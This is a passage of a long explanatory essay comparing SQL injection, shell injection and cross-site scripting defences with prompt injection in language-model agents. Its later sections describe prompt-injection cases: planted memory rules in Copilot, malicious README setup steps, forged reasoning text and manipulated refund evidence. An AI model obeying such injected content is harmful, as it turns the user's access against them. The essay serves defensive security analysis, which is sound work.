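Developers could get a similar guarantee from the database itself. MySQL, a widely used database, added parameterised queries in June 2004, calling them "prepared statements". CISA (the US government's cybersecurity agency) and the FBI recommend parameterised queries as the way to eliminate SQL injection flaws in *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024). The agencies accept that cleaning the input may stop some attacks, but call such techniques "brittle, difficult to enforce at scale" and often possible to bypass.

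A parameterised query protects only the place where a developer uses it. The largest application Su and Wassermann tested was an online bookshop with around 9,000 lines of code, which built queries in 56 places. If a developer parameterises 55 of those queries but builds the last by joining user input into a string, the database is still open to injection.

Su and Wassermann needed to add only 18 checks to the bookshop, because many of its queries passed through a shared function. A software company can put parameterised queries into such a function, or into a library, so that its developers get the safe version unless they deliberately avoid it. CISA and the FBI advise this, along with an automatic check on each proposed code change to catch any query that bypasses the safe version. The aim is to keep one developer's mistake from exposing the data of millions of people.

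Placeholders can stand only for values, however. The names of tables and columns are part of the structure that the database has to know in advance. Many sites let visitors choose which column to sort a list by, and developers often add that choice to the query by joining strings. GCVE, a public database of software flaws, lists an example from February 2026 in FacturaScripts, an open-source business program. The flaw was in the ORDER BY clause, which sets the sort order. A safe program checks the visitor's choice against a fixed list of column names and inserts its own copy of the matching name.

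Parameterised queries also accept a well-formed value that the user has no right to supply. If the card shop never checks who is asking, a visitor can type Mary's name and see Mary's cards, and the parse tree will be exactly as the programmer intended. This resembles the changed address in Bob's meeting notes. The weakness is separate from injection and needs its own remedy, a check on what each user may see. MITRE, the non-profit organisation that maintains the standard list of weakness types, ranks this kind of flaw 24th in its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from 30th a year earlier.

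### Command strings and argument lists

A shell is a program that interprets typed commands on an operating system. Programs can also send commands to a shell to start other programs, and injection then works much as it does in SQL. Suppose a website makes thumbnails by sending a shell a line made up of the word "resize", the uploaded photo's name and the new file's name. The shell parses the line to find where each command and argument ends. Some characters separate commands, so an attacker can put one in the photo's name, followed by a second command for the shell to run.

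Su and Wassermann's definition also applies to shell injection, with the shell's grammar in place of SQL's. They add that programs other than websites are also at risk. If a program that runs with an administrator's rights builds commands this way, a user with few rights can use it to run any command as the administrator.

The counterpart of a parameterised query is a list of arguments. The website has the operating system start the resizing program with two separate arguments, the photo's name and the new file's name. On Linux and similar systems, the operating system passes the list directly to the program and no shell reads it, so a command separator in the photo's name is just another character in the name.

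The resizing program still interprets its arguments, though. By convention, an argument that begins with a hyphen is an option that changes how the program behaves. If an attacker uploads a photo whose name starts with a hyphen, the program may treat the name as an option, and some programs have options that overwrite files or run other programs. In this attack, called argument injection, the arguments stay separate, and the harm comes from how the program parses them. Many programs accept a special argument that marks the end of the options, but the developer has to know that the program supports it and remember to include it.

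Passing arguments as a list was less safe than it looked on Windows, because Windows gives a new program a single string instead of a list. A programming language's library therefore joins the arguments into a string, quoting them where necessary, and the receiving program splits the string again. This works as long as both follow the same rules. But when a program starts a batch file (a script of Windows commands), Windows silently opens its command shell to run it, and the shell has different rules for quotes.

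In April 2024, a security researcher known as RyotaK disclosed that the libraries of several languages had not allowed for this. Even when a developer passed a proper list of arguments to a batch file, an attacker who controlled one of the arguments could run commands. Rust, Node.js, PHP and Haskell all released fixes. Rust's maintainers could not find a quoting method that worked in every case, so they made the library return an error whenever it could not quote an argument safely. The flaw affected only programs that ran batch files with untrusted arguments, but the developers of those programs had followed the standard advice. On Windows, the libraries relied on escaping to keep arguments separate, and it failed for the usual reason, which is that the maintainers had mispredicted how another program would parse the text.

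### Why SQL injection is still common

David C, who gives no figures, says that SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL but few had dealt with the risks. He says a decade of data leaks then led to better defaults, and that the flaw is now rare in websites.

The rankings appear to contradict him. MITRE's newest list, from December 2025, ranks SQL injection second among all software weaknesses, up from third. It was also the second most frequently reported flaw in 2006, with 14% of that year's records. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports that the number of new SQL injection records rose by almost 1,000 in a year. GCVE now lists 28,615 SQL injection vulnerabilities.

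These figures count flaws that someone found and reported, so they don't show how many websites are vulnerable. A flaw in a program with a few dozen users adds as much to the count as a flaw in one with millions. Comparisons between years are also less reliable because the total number of reports rose and MITRE changed how it assigns flaws to categories. SQL injection could therefore have become rare on typical websites while researchers keep finding it in the many programs that are less carefully written.

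Evidence from real attacks partly supports David C. CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2026) applies the usual scoring method only to flaws in that catalogue. SQL injection, with four exploited flaws in the main list's count, is not in the top ten. Shell command injection, ninth in the main list, ranks first, with 20 exploited flaws.

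MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026) suggests several possible reasons for such differences. Scanning tools find some weaknesses easily, so those get reported more. Attackers may prefer flaws that let them run their own code, as shell injection does. Defenders may also miss some kinds of attack, so a low count could partly reflect poor detection.

A few exploited flaws can still do great damage. In 2023, criminals used SQL injection to attack MOVEit, a Progress Software product that companies use to transfer sensitive data, affecting thousands of organisations. SecurityWeek's *US Government Urges Software Makers to Eliminate SQL Injection Vulnerabilities* links the 2024 alert from CISA and the FBI to this attack. Prepared statements had been available in MySQL for 19 years by then.

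A more recent case involved Metabase, a program for analysing company data. SC Media's *CISA adds Metabase, Windows and Cisco Secure Firewall flaws to exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) reported in August 2026 that attackers could use a SQL injection flaw to become administrators without logging in and then steal data. The flaw was a zero-day, meaning attackers exploited it before a fix was available.

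CISA blames the survival of well-known software flaws on company culture more than on the available techniques. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) reports on the agency's review of 2024 and 2025, which found that 41.5% of the catalogue's entries belong to what MITRE calls "stubborn weaknesses". These have been in the top 25 almost every year since 2019, and they include memory errors and other flaws as well as injection. Three of the ten most common weaknesses would have met MITRE's 2007 standard for an "unforgivable" flaw, meaning a well-documented mistake with an obvious and trivial attack. CISA has urged companies for years to design such flaws out of their products, but Zorz notes that too many have been slow to respond.

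The record shows that separation protects nobody until a developer adopts it. Supporters of filters could fairly add that a customer can install a firewall the same day. But the slow adoption of parameterised queries does not show that filters would have been enough, because websites had escaping, blocklists and firewalls throughout the years when SQL injection was at its worst. None of the sources on MOVEit or Metabase attributes the problem to an attack that got through a parameterised query. CISA and the FBI describe software that mixed user data into its commands.

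The gap looks even wider for shell injection. Programs have been able to pass argument lists for decades, yet shell injection leads the ranking of exploited weaknesses. MITRE's figures don't show how many of the 20 flaws an argument list would have prevented. It might not have prevented all of them, since argument lists don't stop argument injection and can fail with batch files.

### What firewalls remain useful for

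Firewalls are most valuable to people who run software they cannot fix themselves. Metabase's cloud service received its update automatically, but customers who ran the program on their own servers had to install it. Such customers can use a firewall rule to block the known attack until they install the update, a practice known as virtual patching. A rule can also block known attacks on an old program whose maker no longer exists.

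The attackers are often not very persistent. According to Zorz, CISA's review found that most compromises in the period came from opportunistic criminals who scanned the internet for known flaws. When a criminal sends the same published attack to thousands of sites, a rule written for that attack can easily block it, and the criminal may move on. An attacker who wants one company's data has more reason to rewrite the attack until it gets past the filter.

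A firewall also logs the attacks it detects, which can warn a company that somebody is probing its site. It is less help with requests like the one for Mary's cards. MITRE notes that firewalls may struggle to detect attacks on authorisation unless someone has trained them for the specific application, because they would need information about which records each user is allowed to see.

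## What cross-site scripting showed about filters and separation

Parameterised queries gave database programmers a separate channel for values. Web developers had no such channel, because a web page reaches the browser as a single text. Most of it is HTML, a language that uses tags to mark headings, links and pictures, and some may be JavaScript programs. Many sites also insert text from users, such as comments and search terms. The browser parses all of this together and runs whatever parses as a script.

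Cross-site scripting, or XSS, is an attack in which an outsider's text runs as a script on somebody else's page. The browser gives the script the same access as the site's own code, so it can read what a visitor types into a form or act on the site in the visitor's name. XSS takes three main forms:

- **Stored:** the site saves the attacker's text, such as a comment, and later shows it to other visitors.
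- **Reflected:** the attacker puts the text in a link. When a victim follows the link, the site copies the text from the request into the page it returns, as a search page does when it repeats the search term.
- **DOM-based:** the site's own JavaScript inserts the text into the page inside the visitor's browser.

### Why the right encoding depends on context

A site can stop text from parsing as code by encoding it, which means replacing special characters with codes that the browser displays as ordinary characters. But CERT/CC's *Understanding Malicious Content Mitigation for Web Developers*, a guide from a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, explains that different characters are special in different parts of a page. Suppose a restaurant guide has to display the name `Fish & "Chips"`:

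| Place in the page | Correct encoding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text of a paragraph | `Fish &amp; "Chips"` | An ampersand starts a character code |
| Description of a picture, in double quotes | `Fish &amp; &quot;Chips&quot;` | A double quote would end the description |
| Search term in a web address | `Fish%20%26%20%22Chips%22` | A space could end the address, and an ampersand would start a new field |
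| Text in a script, in double quotes | `Fish & \"Chips\"` | A double quote would end the text, and the rest would parse as code |

If the site used the paragraph version in the picture's description, the quotation mark before "Chips" would end the description, and the browser would treat "Chips" as a new property of the picture. That does no harm here, but an attacker could choose what came after the quotation mark.

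Contexts can also be nested. For example, a developer can put a short script inside an HTML tag to run when a visitor clicks a button. The browser decodes the HTML codes in that script before running it. If the site has encoded a user's quotation mark only for HTML, the browser turns it back into an ordinary quotation mark before the JavaScript engine reads it. The site therefore has to encode the text for JavaScript first and then for HTML. For a link supplied by a user, encoding alone is not enough, because some kinds of address tell the browser to run code. The site also has to check what kind of address it is.

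CERT/CC also notes that browsers try to repair badly written HTML, so they may treat a character as special when the specification does not. It adds that if a page does not state its character set, the browser may choose one in which other byte sequences stand for the special characters. Text that the site treats as safe may then be unsafe in the browser.

### From the 2000 advisory to the Samy worm

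On 2 February 2000, CERT/CC and several US government bodies published *CERT Advisory CA-2000-02 Malicious HTML Tags Embedded in Client Web Requests*, which warned website owners about cross-site scripting (XSS). Nobody had yet reported a malicious use of the flaw to CERT/CC. The advisory cautioned that removing dangerous characters from input "leaves a number of risks unaddressed". It encouraged developers to allow only characters they knew to be safe, and to check the text as they generated the page.

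The accompanying guide gives reasons for both recommendations. A list of safe characters was more reliable because nobody could be sure of having found every dangerous combination. Text can also reach a site's database by routes other than a web form, so a check on incoming requests may never examine it. PHP's magic quotes, which also acted on incoming text, had a related weakness.

MySpace could not follow the simplest version of this advice. Its users decorated their profiles with HTML, and encoding every tag would have removed that feature. MySpace instead filtered out script tags and certain words. In October 2005, Samy Kamkar wrote a profile that got past the filter because some browsers also ran code in style rules, even if the code's keywords were written in nonstandard ways. When people viewed the profile, the code made them add Kamkar as a friend and copied itself into their own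 profiles. It spread to more than a million users in less than a day, and MySpace had to take the site offline to remove it. The filter failed because MySpace, like the makers of web application firewalls, had to predict how another program would parse the text and got it wrong.

### Detectors inside the browser

Browser makers seemed better placed to detect XSS, since their own software parsed the pages. They could also protect visitors to sites whose owners never fixed the flaws.

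NoScript, an add-on for Firefox, began filtering outgoing requests in 2007. It removed anything that looked like an attack, and asked the user whether to resend the original request if the filter might have made a mistake. Microsoft wanted a filter that ordinary users would hardly notice. Microsoft's *IE 8 XSS Filter Architecture / Implementation* (2008) describes how the one in Internet Explorer 8 worked:

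1. The filter compared each request that led from one site to another with patterns typical of XSS, such as a script tag that loads a file.
2. For each match, it built a signature that allowed for small changes the website might make to the text.
3. It searched the returned page for the signature. If it found one, it replaced a character in the suspected script with "#" so that the script would not run, and told the user.

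The second search reduced false alarms, because a reflected attack must appear both in the request and in the page. It also made the filter miss most stored attacks, because the request that loads the page does not have to contain the attacker's text.

*Regular Expressions Considered Harmful in Client-Side XSS Filters* (Bates, Barth and Jackson, 2010) showed that the filter's patterns approximated the browser's parser poorly. The filter flagged script tags inside a text box, where the browser would only display them. It also missed attacks written in a character set that the patterns could not decode, the kind of mismatch between filter and browser that CERT/CC had described ten years earlier. Another filter, noXSS, simulated the parser more closely, but it made pages load 14% more slowly and still contained errors that an attacker could exploit.

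Bates and colleagues therefore moved the check to a point between the HTML parser and the JavaScript engine. Google turned on their filter, XSS Auditor, by default in Chrome in 2010. Because the parser had already identified the scripts, the Auditor did not have to predict which text the browser would treat as a script. It searched the request for each script and blocked any it found there. The Auditor had no measurable effect on speed.

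To estimate the Auditor's coverage, the team examined 145 working reflected XSS flaws from a public collection and judged that 96.5% were of a kind it was designed to block. They did not test the Auditor against all 145, and they noted that such collections favour flaws that are easy to find. They also expected researchers to keep finding ways around the Auditor, and advised developers to treat it only as a second line of defence.

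In 2014, Stock, Lekies and colleagues, in *Precise client-side protection against DOM-based Cross-Site Scripting*, tested the Auditor on 1,602 real DOM-based flaws. Their software generated attacks that got past it for 73% of them. This is consistent with the earlier estimate, because the Auditor's designers had aimed at reflected attacks, but it shows that even a well-placed check can have gaps. Some JavaScript functions run text as code without sending it through the HTML parser, so the Auditor never examined that text. Google had also stopped checking fragments that scripts added to a page, because the checks slowed some sites down. The Auditor therefore did not meet the reference monitor standard of complete mediation.

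Stock and colleagues proposed tracking each character from its source and stopping the parser whenever an attacker's characters formed code. This would have made the browser's defence much more like SQLCHECK.

### Flaws that the detectors introduced

The filters could also make safe websites vulnerable. At a conference in 2010, David Lindsay and Eduardo Vela Nava showed that attackers could trigger Internet Explorer's filter on a page with no XSS flaw. The filter changed a character, which could alter how the browser parsed the rest of the page and turn safely enclosed text into a script. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers reveal Internet Explorer 8 XSS filtering flaw* lists Google, Wikipedia, Twitter and Microsoft's own Bing among the exposed sites. Microsoft released a patch, and its *Creating XSS* later confirmed that the filter's changes had enabled XSS. Bates and colleagues report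 that Google, YouTube and Blogger turned the filter off for their own pages.

A simpler problem also affected Chrome. An attacker could copy one of a site's own scripts into a link to that site. The browser then found the same script in both the request and the page, treated it as a reflected attack, and disabled it, even if the script protected the site.

The developers responded by making Chrome block the whole page instead of the one script, according to *XSS Auditor*, a document from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. This created another leak, because an attacker could guess at text in a victim's page, put the guess in the link, and learn whether it was right by seeing whether Chrome blocked the page. Chrome later went back to disabling individual scripts, which restored the earlier problem, as Braun pointed out in *Chrome switching the XSSAuditor to filter mode re-enables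 old attack*.

*Intent to Deprecate and Remove* (Sepez, 2019) gives Google's reasons for abandoning the Auditor: attackers had many ways around it, it broke some legitimate sites, and the leaks between sites were hard to fix. Sepez also wrote that "once detected, there's nothing good to do", meaning that neither disabling a script nor blocking a page was a good response.

Other browser makers reached similar conclusions. Microsoft retired the filter in its newer browser, Edge, in July 2018. Lawrence (2018), in *An Update on the Edge XSS Filter*, explained that its drawbacks had long outweighed its benefits, and noted that Firefox had never included one. Apple kept the Auditor longer in WebKit, the software that displays pages in Safari. Fulgham (2021), in *Intent to Remove*, called it a great idea in its day but its remaining benefit "small (perhaps nonexistent)".

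None of these announcements gives a count of real attacks that the filters stopped. Security Boulevard's *Google plans to remove XSS Auditor used for detecting XSS vulnerabilities* (2019) quotes Vela Nava, by then a security engineer at Google, as saying Google had found no evidence that the Auditor stopped any. A filter might have discouraged some simple attacks without leaving such evidence, but the makers had to weigh that unmeasured benefit against well-documented harm.

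Some of that harm was specific to comparing requests with pages, and a prompt injection detector need not leak information in the same way. But any detector that blocks automatically lets an attacker cause false alarms on purpose.

### Templates that choose the encoding

On the website's side, developers made encoding automatic. They write a page as a template, with gaps where values will go, and a library encodes each value as it fills the gap. Some libraries use the same HTML encoding everywhere, which protects the text of a paragraph but not a value inside a script. Others, such as the HTML template library in the Go programming language, parse the template to determine the context of each gap. They would encode the restaurant's name differently for each row of the table above, without the developer having to know the rules.

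This is the closest web equivalent to a parameterised query, because the library writes each value so that it cannot change the structure of the page. Unlike a database, though, the browser receives a single text and has to parse it all, so the guarantee depends on how accurately the library accounts for the browser's parsing. It also depends on the template being trustworthy. If a developer builds the template by joining in a user's text, the library cannot distinguish that text from the developer's own.

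Most libraries let developers insert raw HTML. React, a widely used JavaScript library, encodes text by default and calls its main exception `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`. The name makes unsafe uses easy for reviewers to find, and a company can reject them automatically.

### When users need some HTML

Templates do not solve MySpace's problem, because a site that lets users format their text has to accept some markup. Webmail has to accept it too, because it displays HTML messages from strangers. These sites use an HTML sanitiser, which takes untrusted HTML and returns a safe version.

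A good sanitiser parses the HTML into a tree, as a browser would, and checks every tag and attribute against an allowlist. The allowlist might permit bold text, lists and links to ordinary web addresses. The sanitiser discards everything else, including scripts and any tag it does not recognise, and writes the remaining tree out as clean HTML.

MySpace's filter blocked a list of known dangers, so it failed when a browser accepted something dangerous that was missing from the list. An allowlist sanitiser removes any unfamiliar tag, even if nobody has yet worked out how to abuse it. It also removes harmless and malicious scripts alike, so it doesn't depend on detecting the author's intent.

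How a sanitiser parses HTML matters as much as the list. Many developers tried to clean HTML by matching text patterns, which is unreliable because HTML's rules are too complicated for such patterns. Even sanitisers that parse properly have had serious flaws. Browsers sometimes change HTML when they write a parsed tree out as text and parse it again, and this can turn harmless-looking markup into a script. Researchers used this to get past several popular sanitisers and plant working attacks in webmail services, including Yahoo! Mail.

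The sanitiser and the browser had again parsed the same text differently. A sanitiser avoids much of this risk if it passes the browser the finished tree instead of text that needs parsing again. Browser developers have worked on a built-in sanitiser, which uses the browser's own parser and inserts the result directly into the page.

Content that a sanitiser permits can still deceive users. For example, an allowed link can lead to a fraudulent shop. The CERT advisory also warned that, even without running a script, attackers could use a form to trick visitors into giving away information, so a site has to decide whether its users need forms.

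### Content Security Policy

Developers sometimes forget to encode a value or choose the wrong sanitiser settings. Content Security Policy (CSP), which dates from 2010, is meant to limit the damage from these mistakes. The website sends the browser a policy listing where scripts may come from, and the browser refuses to run scripts from anywhere else. An attacker who manages to add a script to the page may therefore still be unable to run it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives CSP as an example of how browsers can load new code while limiting what that code can do.

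The browser enforces the policy, but each site has to write its own. In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016) used Google's search index to collect 26,011 distinct policies from about 1.7 million hosts, then tested automatically whether an attacker could get around each one.

| Policies | Number | Share that an attacker could bypass |
|---|---|---|
| All distinct policies | 26,011 | 94.72% |
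| Enforced policies meant to restrict scripts | 22,425 | 94.68% |
| Restrictive policies without obviously unsafe settings | 2,437 | 51.05% |

The most common mistake was deliberately turning on a setting called `unsafe-inline`, which allows all scripts written directly into a page, including an attacker's. CSP blocks these scripts by default because the browser cannot tell the developer's from an attacker's. Many existing sites relied on such scripts, and Microsoft's *Introducing support for Content Security Policy Level 2* acknowledges that the first version of CSP was difficult to apply to those sites. Developers could avoid rewriting their pages by turning on `unsafe-inline`. Of the enforced policies meant to restrict scripts, 87.63% used it without the safeguard that would have made it harmless.

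The stricter policies usually failed because of the domains they allowed. Many web services return a script that includes text chosen by whoever requests it. This is normally harmless, but if the service is on an allowed domain, an attacker can use it to run code. Weichselbaum and colleagues found this or a similar weakness on 14 of the 15 domains that sites most often allowed. The median policy listed 12 domains, and 94.8% of policies that long were open to attack.

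The paper also reports that CSP gave no protection against XSS on 99.34% of the hosts that used it. That figure gives heavy weight to a few services, because around a million of the hosts belonged to five e-commerce systems, and one shopping service used the same policy on more than 600,000. The share of distinct policies that failed is a fairer measure of how often developers wrote ineffective ones, though it is probably too low because an automatic test cannot find every weakness.

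Later research suggests that early mistakes only partly explain the difficulty. In *Complex Security Policy*, Roth, Barron and colleagues used archived web pages to follow 10,000 highly ranked domains over several years, and documented a long struggle to introduce CSP. Even a policy that looked secure could fail if it allowed a misspelt domain or one whose registration had expired.

Weichselbaum and colleagues recommended replacing the list of domains with a nonce, a new random code that the site generates for every page. The site puts the nonce in the policy and on each of its own scripts, and the browser runs only scripts with the right nonce. An attacker who adds a script cannot guess the nonce. Another setting, `strict-dynamic`, lets a trusted script load others, so the developer does not have to find every script and add the nonce to it. At the time, fewer than 1% of policies used nonces.

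Hines and colleagues suggested surrounding untrusted text with random markers, which, like a nonce, rely on attackers being unable to guess them. A browser always refuses a script without the nonce, but a language model may still obey the text between the markers.

### Trusted Types and the value of defaults

Nonces do little to stop DOM-based XSS when one of the site's approved scripts turns an attacker's text into code. Browsers offer many functions that treat ordinary text as HTML or JavaScript, and a large site may call them in thousands of places.

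Trusted Types, which Chrome introduced in 2020 and Safari added in 2025, restricts these functions. When a site turns it on, the browser makes them reject ordinary text and accept only special objects, which the site creates through a small number of approved functions that encode, sanitise or check the text. A reviewer can then concentrate on the approved functions instead of reading all of the site's code. But if one of them approves any text without checking it, the site is as vulnerable as before.

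Vumetric's *Google Chrome is ditching its XSS detection tool* (2019) presented the removal of the XSS Auditor as a move to Trusted Types. Google already applied the same principle to its own code. In 2021, its engineers Pei Wang, Julian Bangert and Christoph Kern described how the company gave developers safe replacements for dangerous functions and set its build tools to reject code that used the originals. The rules applied to tens of thousands of engineers, and XSS flaws became less common over two years. In 2024, Kern described them as very rare across hundreds of Google applications built this way.

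These results come from one company, Google, reporting on its own software, with no comparable group of developers who worked without the rules. Google also had advantages few other companies have, including shared tools that could enforce a rule everywhere and specialists who could help with exceptions. The results still suggest that developers can avoid most XSS when the safe method is the only one that works.

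XSS remains a problem on the wider web, and it ranks first in MITRE's 2025 list of dangerous weaknesses, ahead of SQL injection. Narisetty and colleagues say that output encoding and CSP contained XSS, but this overstates CSP's contribution, since many CSP policies gave no protection. The claim is better supported for encoding, but mainly where a library applies it automatically. Developers who use such a library get the protection without extra work, whereas those who write a CSP have to know every script the site needs and which of the trusted domains are safe. Trusted Types falls between the two, because the browser enforces it but each site has to turn it on and adapt its code.

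Writing a policy for an agent may be even harder. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that a website's owner decides which code its pages include, while an agent's user often gives an incomplete request and expects the agent to find further instructions as it works.

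## Whether the comparison with SQL holds for language models

A database can parse a query before it receives any user's values, and a browser can block a script from the wrong source. Agent developers can copy these defences only if a language model, or the software around it, has a similar mechanism.

### One channel for commands and data

When Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, he hoped for an equivalent of SQL's parameterised query, in which a developer would send GPT-3 its instructions in one parameter and named blocks of data in others, and the model would treat them differently. He added in an update that one OpenAI model already accepted an instruction and an input separately, but injections in the input still worked. Four days after naming the attack, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection and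 cross-site scripting but had no reliable way to beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he thought parameterised prompts were extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the existing language model architecture.

In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), the security technologist Bruce Schneier compares prompt injection with older attacks that exploit the mixing of data and commands. Like Hines and colleagues, he starts with the telephone callers who imitated control tones. AT&T sometimes changed the tones, made them more complicated or tried to keep them secret, but this kind of fraud ended only when a new standard in the 1980s gave commands their own channel. Schneier sees the same problem in SQL injection and in buffer overflows, where an attacker sends a program so much data that the computer treats some of it as commands. CERT.at, Austria's computer emergency response team,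 made the same comparison with telephone tones in December 2025.

Narisetty and colleagues also cite buffer overflows as a case where structural defenses succeeded and detection failed, because the fixes included memory that cannot run as code. Modern processors let an operating system mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, which stops an attacker from sending in new code and running it. This fix was incomplete because, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes, attackers then learned to reuse code already in memory.

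Parameterised queries come closer to a complete fix, and Willison (2025) uses them as the standard for judging other defences. He says that a developer who uses them is completely protected against SQL injection, and so rejects the argument that a defence that works 99% of the time is worthwhile because no security fix is perfect.

None of these writers expects to find such a cure inside current models. Schneier argues that a model is useful because its data affects what it does, so engineers cannot separate data from control as they did in the telephone network. He does expect that someone will eventually find a way. Narisetty and colleagues cite the low separation scores that Zverev and colleagues measured, and conclude that developers have to enforce the boundary outside the model. The scores are a good reason not to rely on a boundary inside the model now, though they don't prove that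 future models will lack one.

### The NCSC's objection

David C argued in December 2025 that the comparison is dangerous. He had noticed that many security professionals with web application experience assumed prompt injection was conceptually similar to SQL injection. Someone who believes this may expect a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection and build a product that depends on it.

David C's technical argument is that a database engine carries out instructions but only stores data or uses it in a query, so a parameterised query enforces a distinction that already exists. A language model has no such distinction, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Detectors, markers and training all try to add one, so he thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

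This is a strong argument about current models, but it does not prove the same of all possible ones. Computer memory also holds instructions and data in the same form, and engineers added marks to keep them apart. Those marks work because running an instruction is a distinct operation, which the processor can block. A model has no such operation, since a sentence in an email passes through the same computation whether the model obeys it, translates it or summarises it. This helps explain why the *ASIDE* models could have a perfectly readable label on every token and still follow instructions in the data.

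Researchers are still trying to build the boundary into the model. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) proposes adding three components to a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. These components use the origin of each piece of text while the model generates its answer. The application supplies the origin, so the model does not have to guess it. Such a design would answer David C only if it made the model incapable of obeying text with the wrong origin, not just less likely to obey it.

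### The confused deputy

David C suggests treating prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem, in which an attacker with few privileges gets a more privileged program to act for them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story of such a problem at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler that recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so the compiler had permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

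Hardy considers and rejects having the compiler check the file names. Some people had good reasons to send output to that directory, and the billing file was not the only sensitive one in it, so the compiler might have needed changing whenever someone added a file. Blocklists against SQL injection had the same weakness, and in Hardy's case the "attack" was an ordinary file name.

In Hardy's analysis, the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own permission, and could not indicate which one it was using. Tymshare first added a command for switching between them, but some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer without one for the billing file could not make the compiler write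 to that file by typing its name.

An agent is in a similar position when it reads a stranger's email while holding the user's access to files and accounts. But capabilities work for the compiler because its programmer knows which output belongs to the customer and can attach the right authority to it. In an agent, the model decides whose request it is carrying out, and an attacker can influence that decision. Ye and colleagues found that forged text imitating a model's own reasoning succeeded in 61% of attacks, but in only 10% when they kept the argument and changed the style. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and says developers can make its confusion less likely and less harmful but cannot eliminate it.

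He therefore advises developers to assume that a successful injection can do whatever an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools could do, and to limit those actions with deterministic safeguards that contain no language model. He recommends a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. An agent that had read the notes in Bob's case would then have no more access than the people who could edit them, much as in Biba's integrity rule. He still recommends marking untrusted text to make attacks harder, and logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may not be a good use for a language model.

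### No grammar that marks commands

Su and Wassermann define SQL injection using the parse tree that every query has. English has grammar too, but its grammar does not determine whether an agent should act on a sentence.

Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, give the example of a document that asks the reader to send a completed report to an address below. That sentence is content to summarise if the user wants a summary, but a legitimate command if the user has asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. No parser could distinguish the two cases from the document alone, because they differ only in what the user requested.

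An attack may contain no command. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and tells it to base the refund on the platform's order record. The record authorises $899.99, but the buyer's evidence gives $1,074.99. The buyer could support the higher figure with an invented policy, a false claim about what the payment system accepts, or a plain statement of the total. A filter that removed every imperative sentence would leave all of these in place.

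This difference seriously weakens the comparison, because parameterised queries depend on the parser. It matters less for tool calls, which do have a formal structure. When a tool call sends an email, software can easily distinguish the recipient from the body, even if nothing can reliably distinguish instructions from facts in the page that led to the call.

### Instructions an agent has to follow

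A customer's name in a database never needs to act as SQL, but an agent often needs to follow instructions from someone other than its user. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to install a program from a public repository. The setup guide, usually a file called README, lists the packages to install and the commands to run. An agent that treated the guide purely as data could describe the installation but not perform it. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) built a test for this problem using 500 README files from different repositories. In the malicious versions, the harmful instruction was in the setup or requirements section, where a reader expects instructions.

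Like setup guides, skills (files that teach an agent how to do a task) and many messages from other people are instructions by design, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) point out in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. Even an agent that only answers questions has to let retrieved text affect its answer, because otherwise there is little point in retrieving it (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026).

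*On Task, Off Track* (2026) proposes a compromise in which outside text may guide how an agent performs a task but cannot authorise a departure from it. The agent could then follow the setup guide's instruction to install a package, but not an instruction to upload the developer's passwords. The rule is sensible, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a departure, since a guide might reasonably require a password to download a private package.

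A boundary between instructions and data inside the model gives no protection when a developer deliberately tells the model to follow the data. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) tested a defence that adds annotations to untrusted text inside the model. Attacks succeeded only when the model had explicit orders to use the data as instructions. The paper compares this to a website that runs a visitor's text as code with the function `eval()`. The model also behaved inconsistently when it had limited permission to follow the data. In one test, it was told to follow a procedure that would produce a certain string, but never to produce that string. Across six nearly identical versions, its behaviour split four to two.

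### Code that a page loads at run time

Web browsers are a better comparison than databases for this part of the problem, because they constantly run new code from other people. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies two protections that make this manageable. First, the browser usually knows where a script came from, because the page gives its address and the browser loads it over an encrypted connection to the named site. The browser can then apply a Content Security Policy. Second, it can put outside content in a sandboxed iframe, a frame within the page that restricts what its contents may do. An advertisement in such a frame can run its own script but cannot read the rest of the page.

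Agents often lack both. The file tool can record which repository a setup guide came from, but the guide may include text copied from elsewhere, and the model mixes the guide with everything else in its context. Memory can hide the source completely. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that planted a rule in the assistant's memory. Such a rule can return in a later session as trusted guidance, even though it came from an untrusted document.

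A developer also cannot restrict one paragraph of the context so that it influences only the installation. The instruction hierarchy is meant to do something similar, but it only makes the model less likely to obey injected instructions. A developer can limit the effects of the agent's actions, for example by running the installation in a container with no passwords and a restricted network connection. A malicious guide could still make the agent install the wrong program there, but could not make it send out secrets that the container did not hold.

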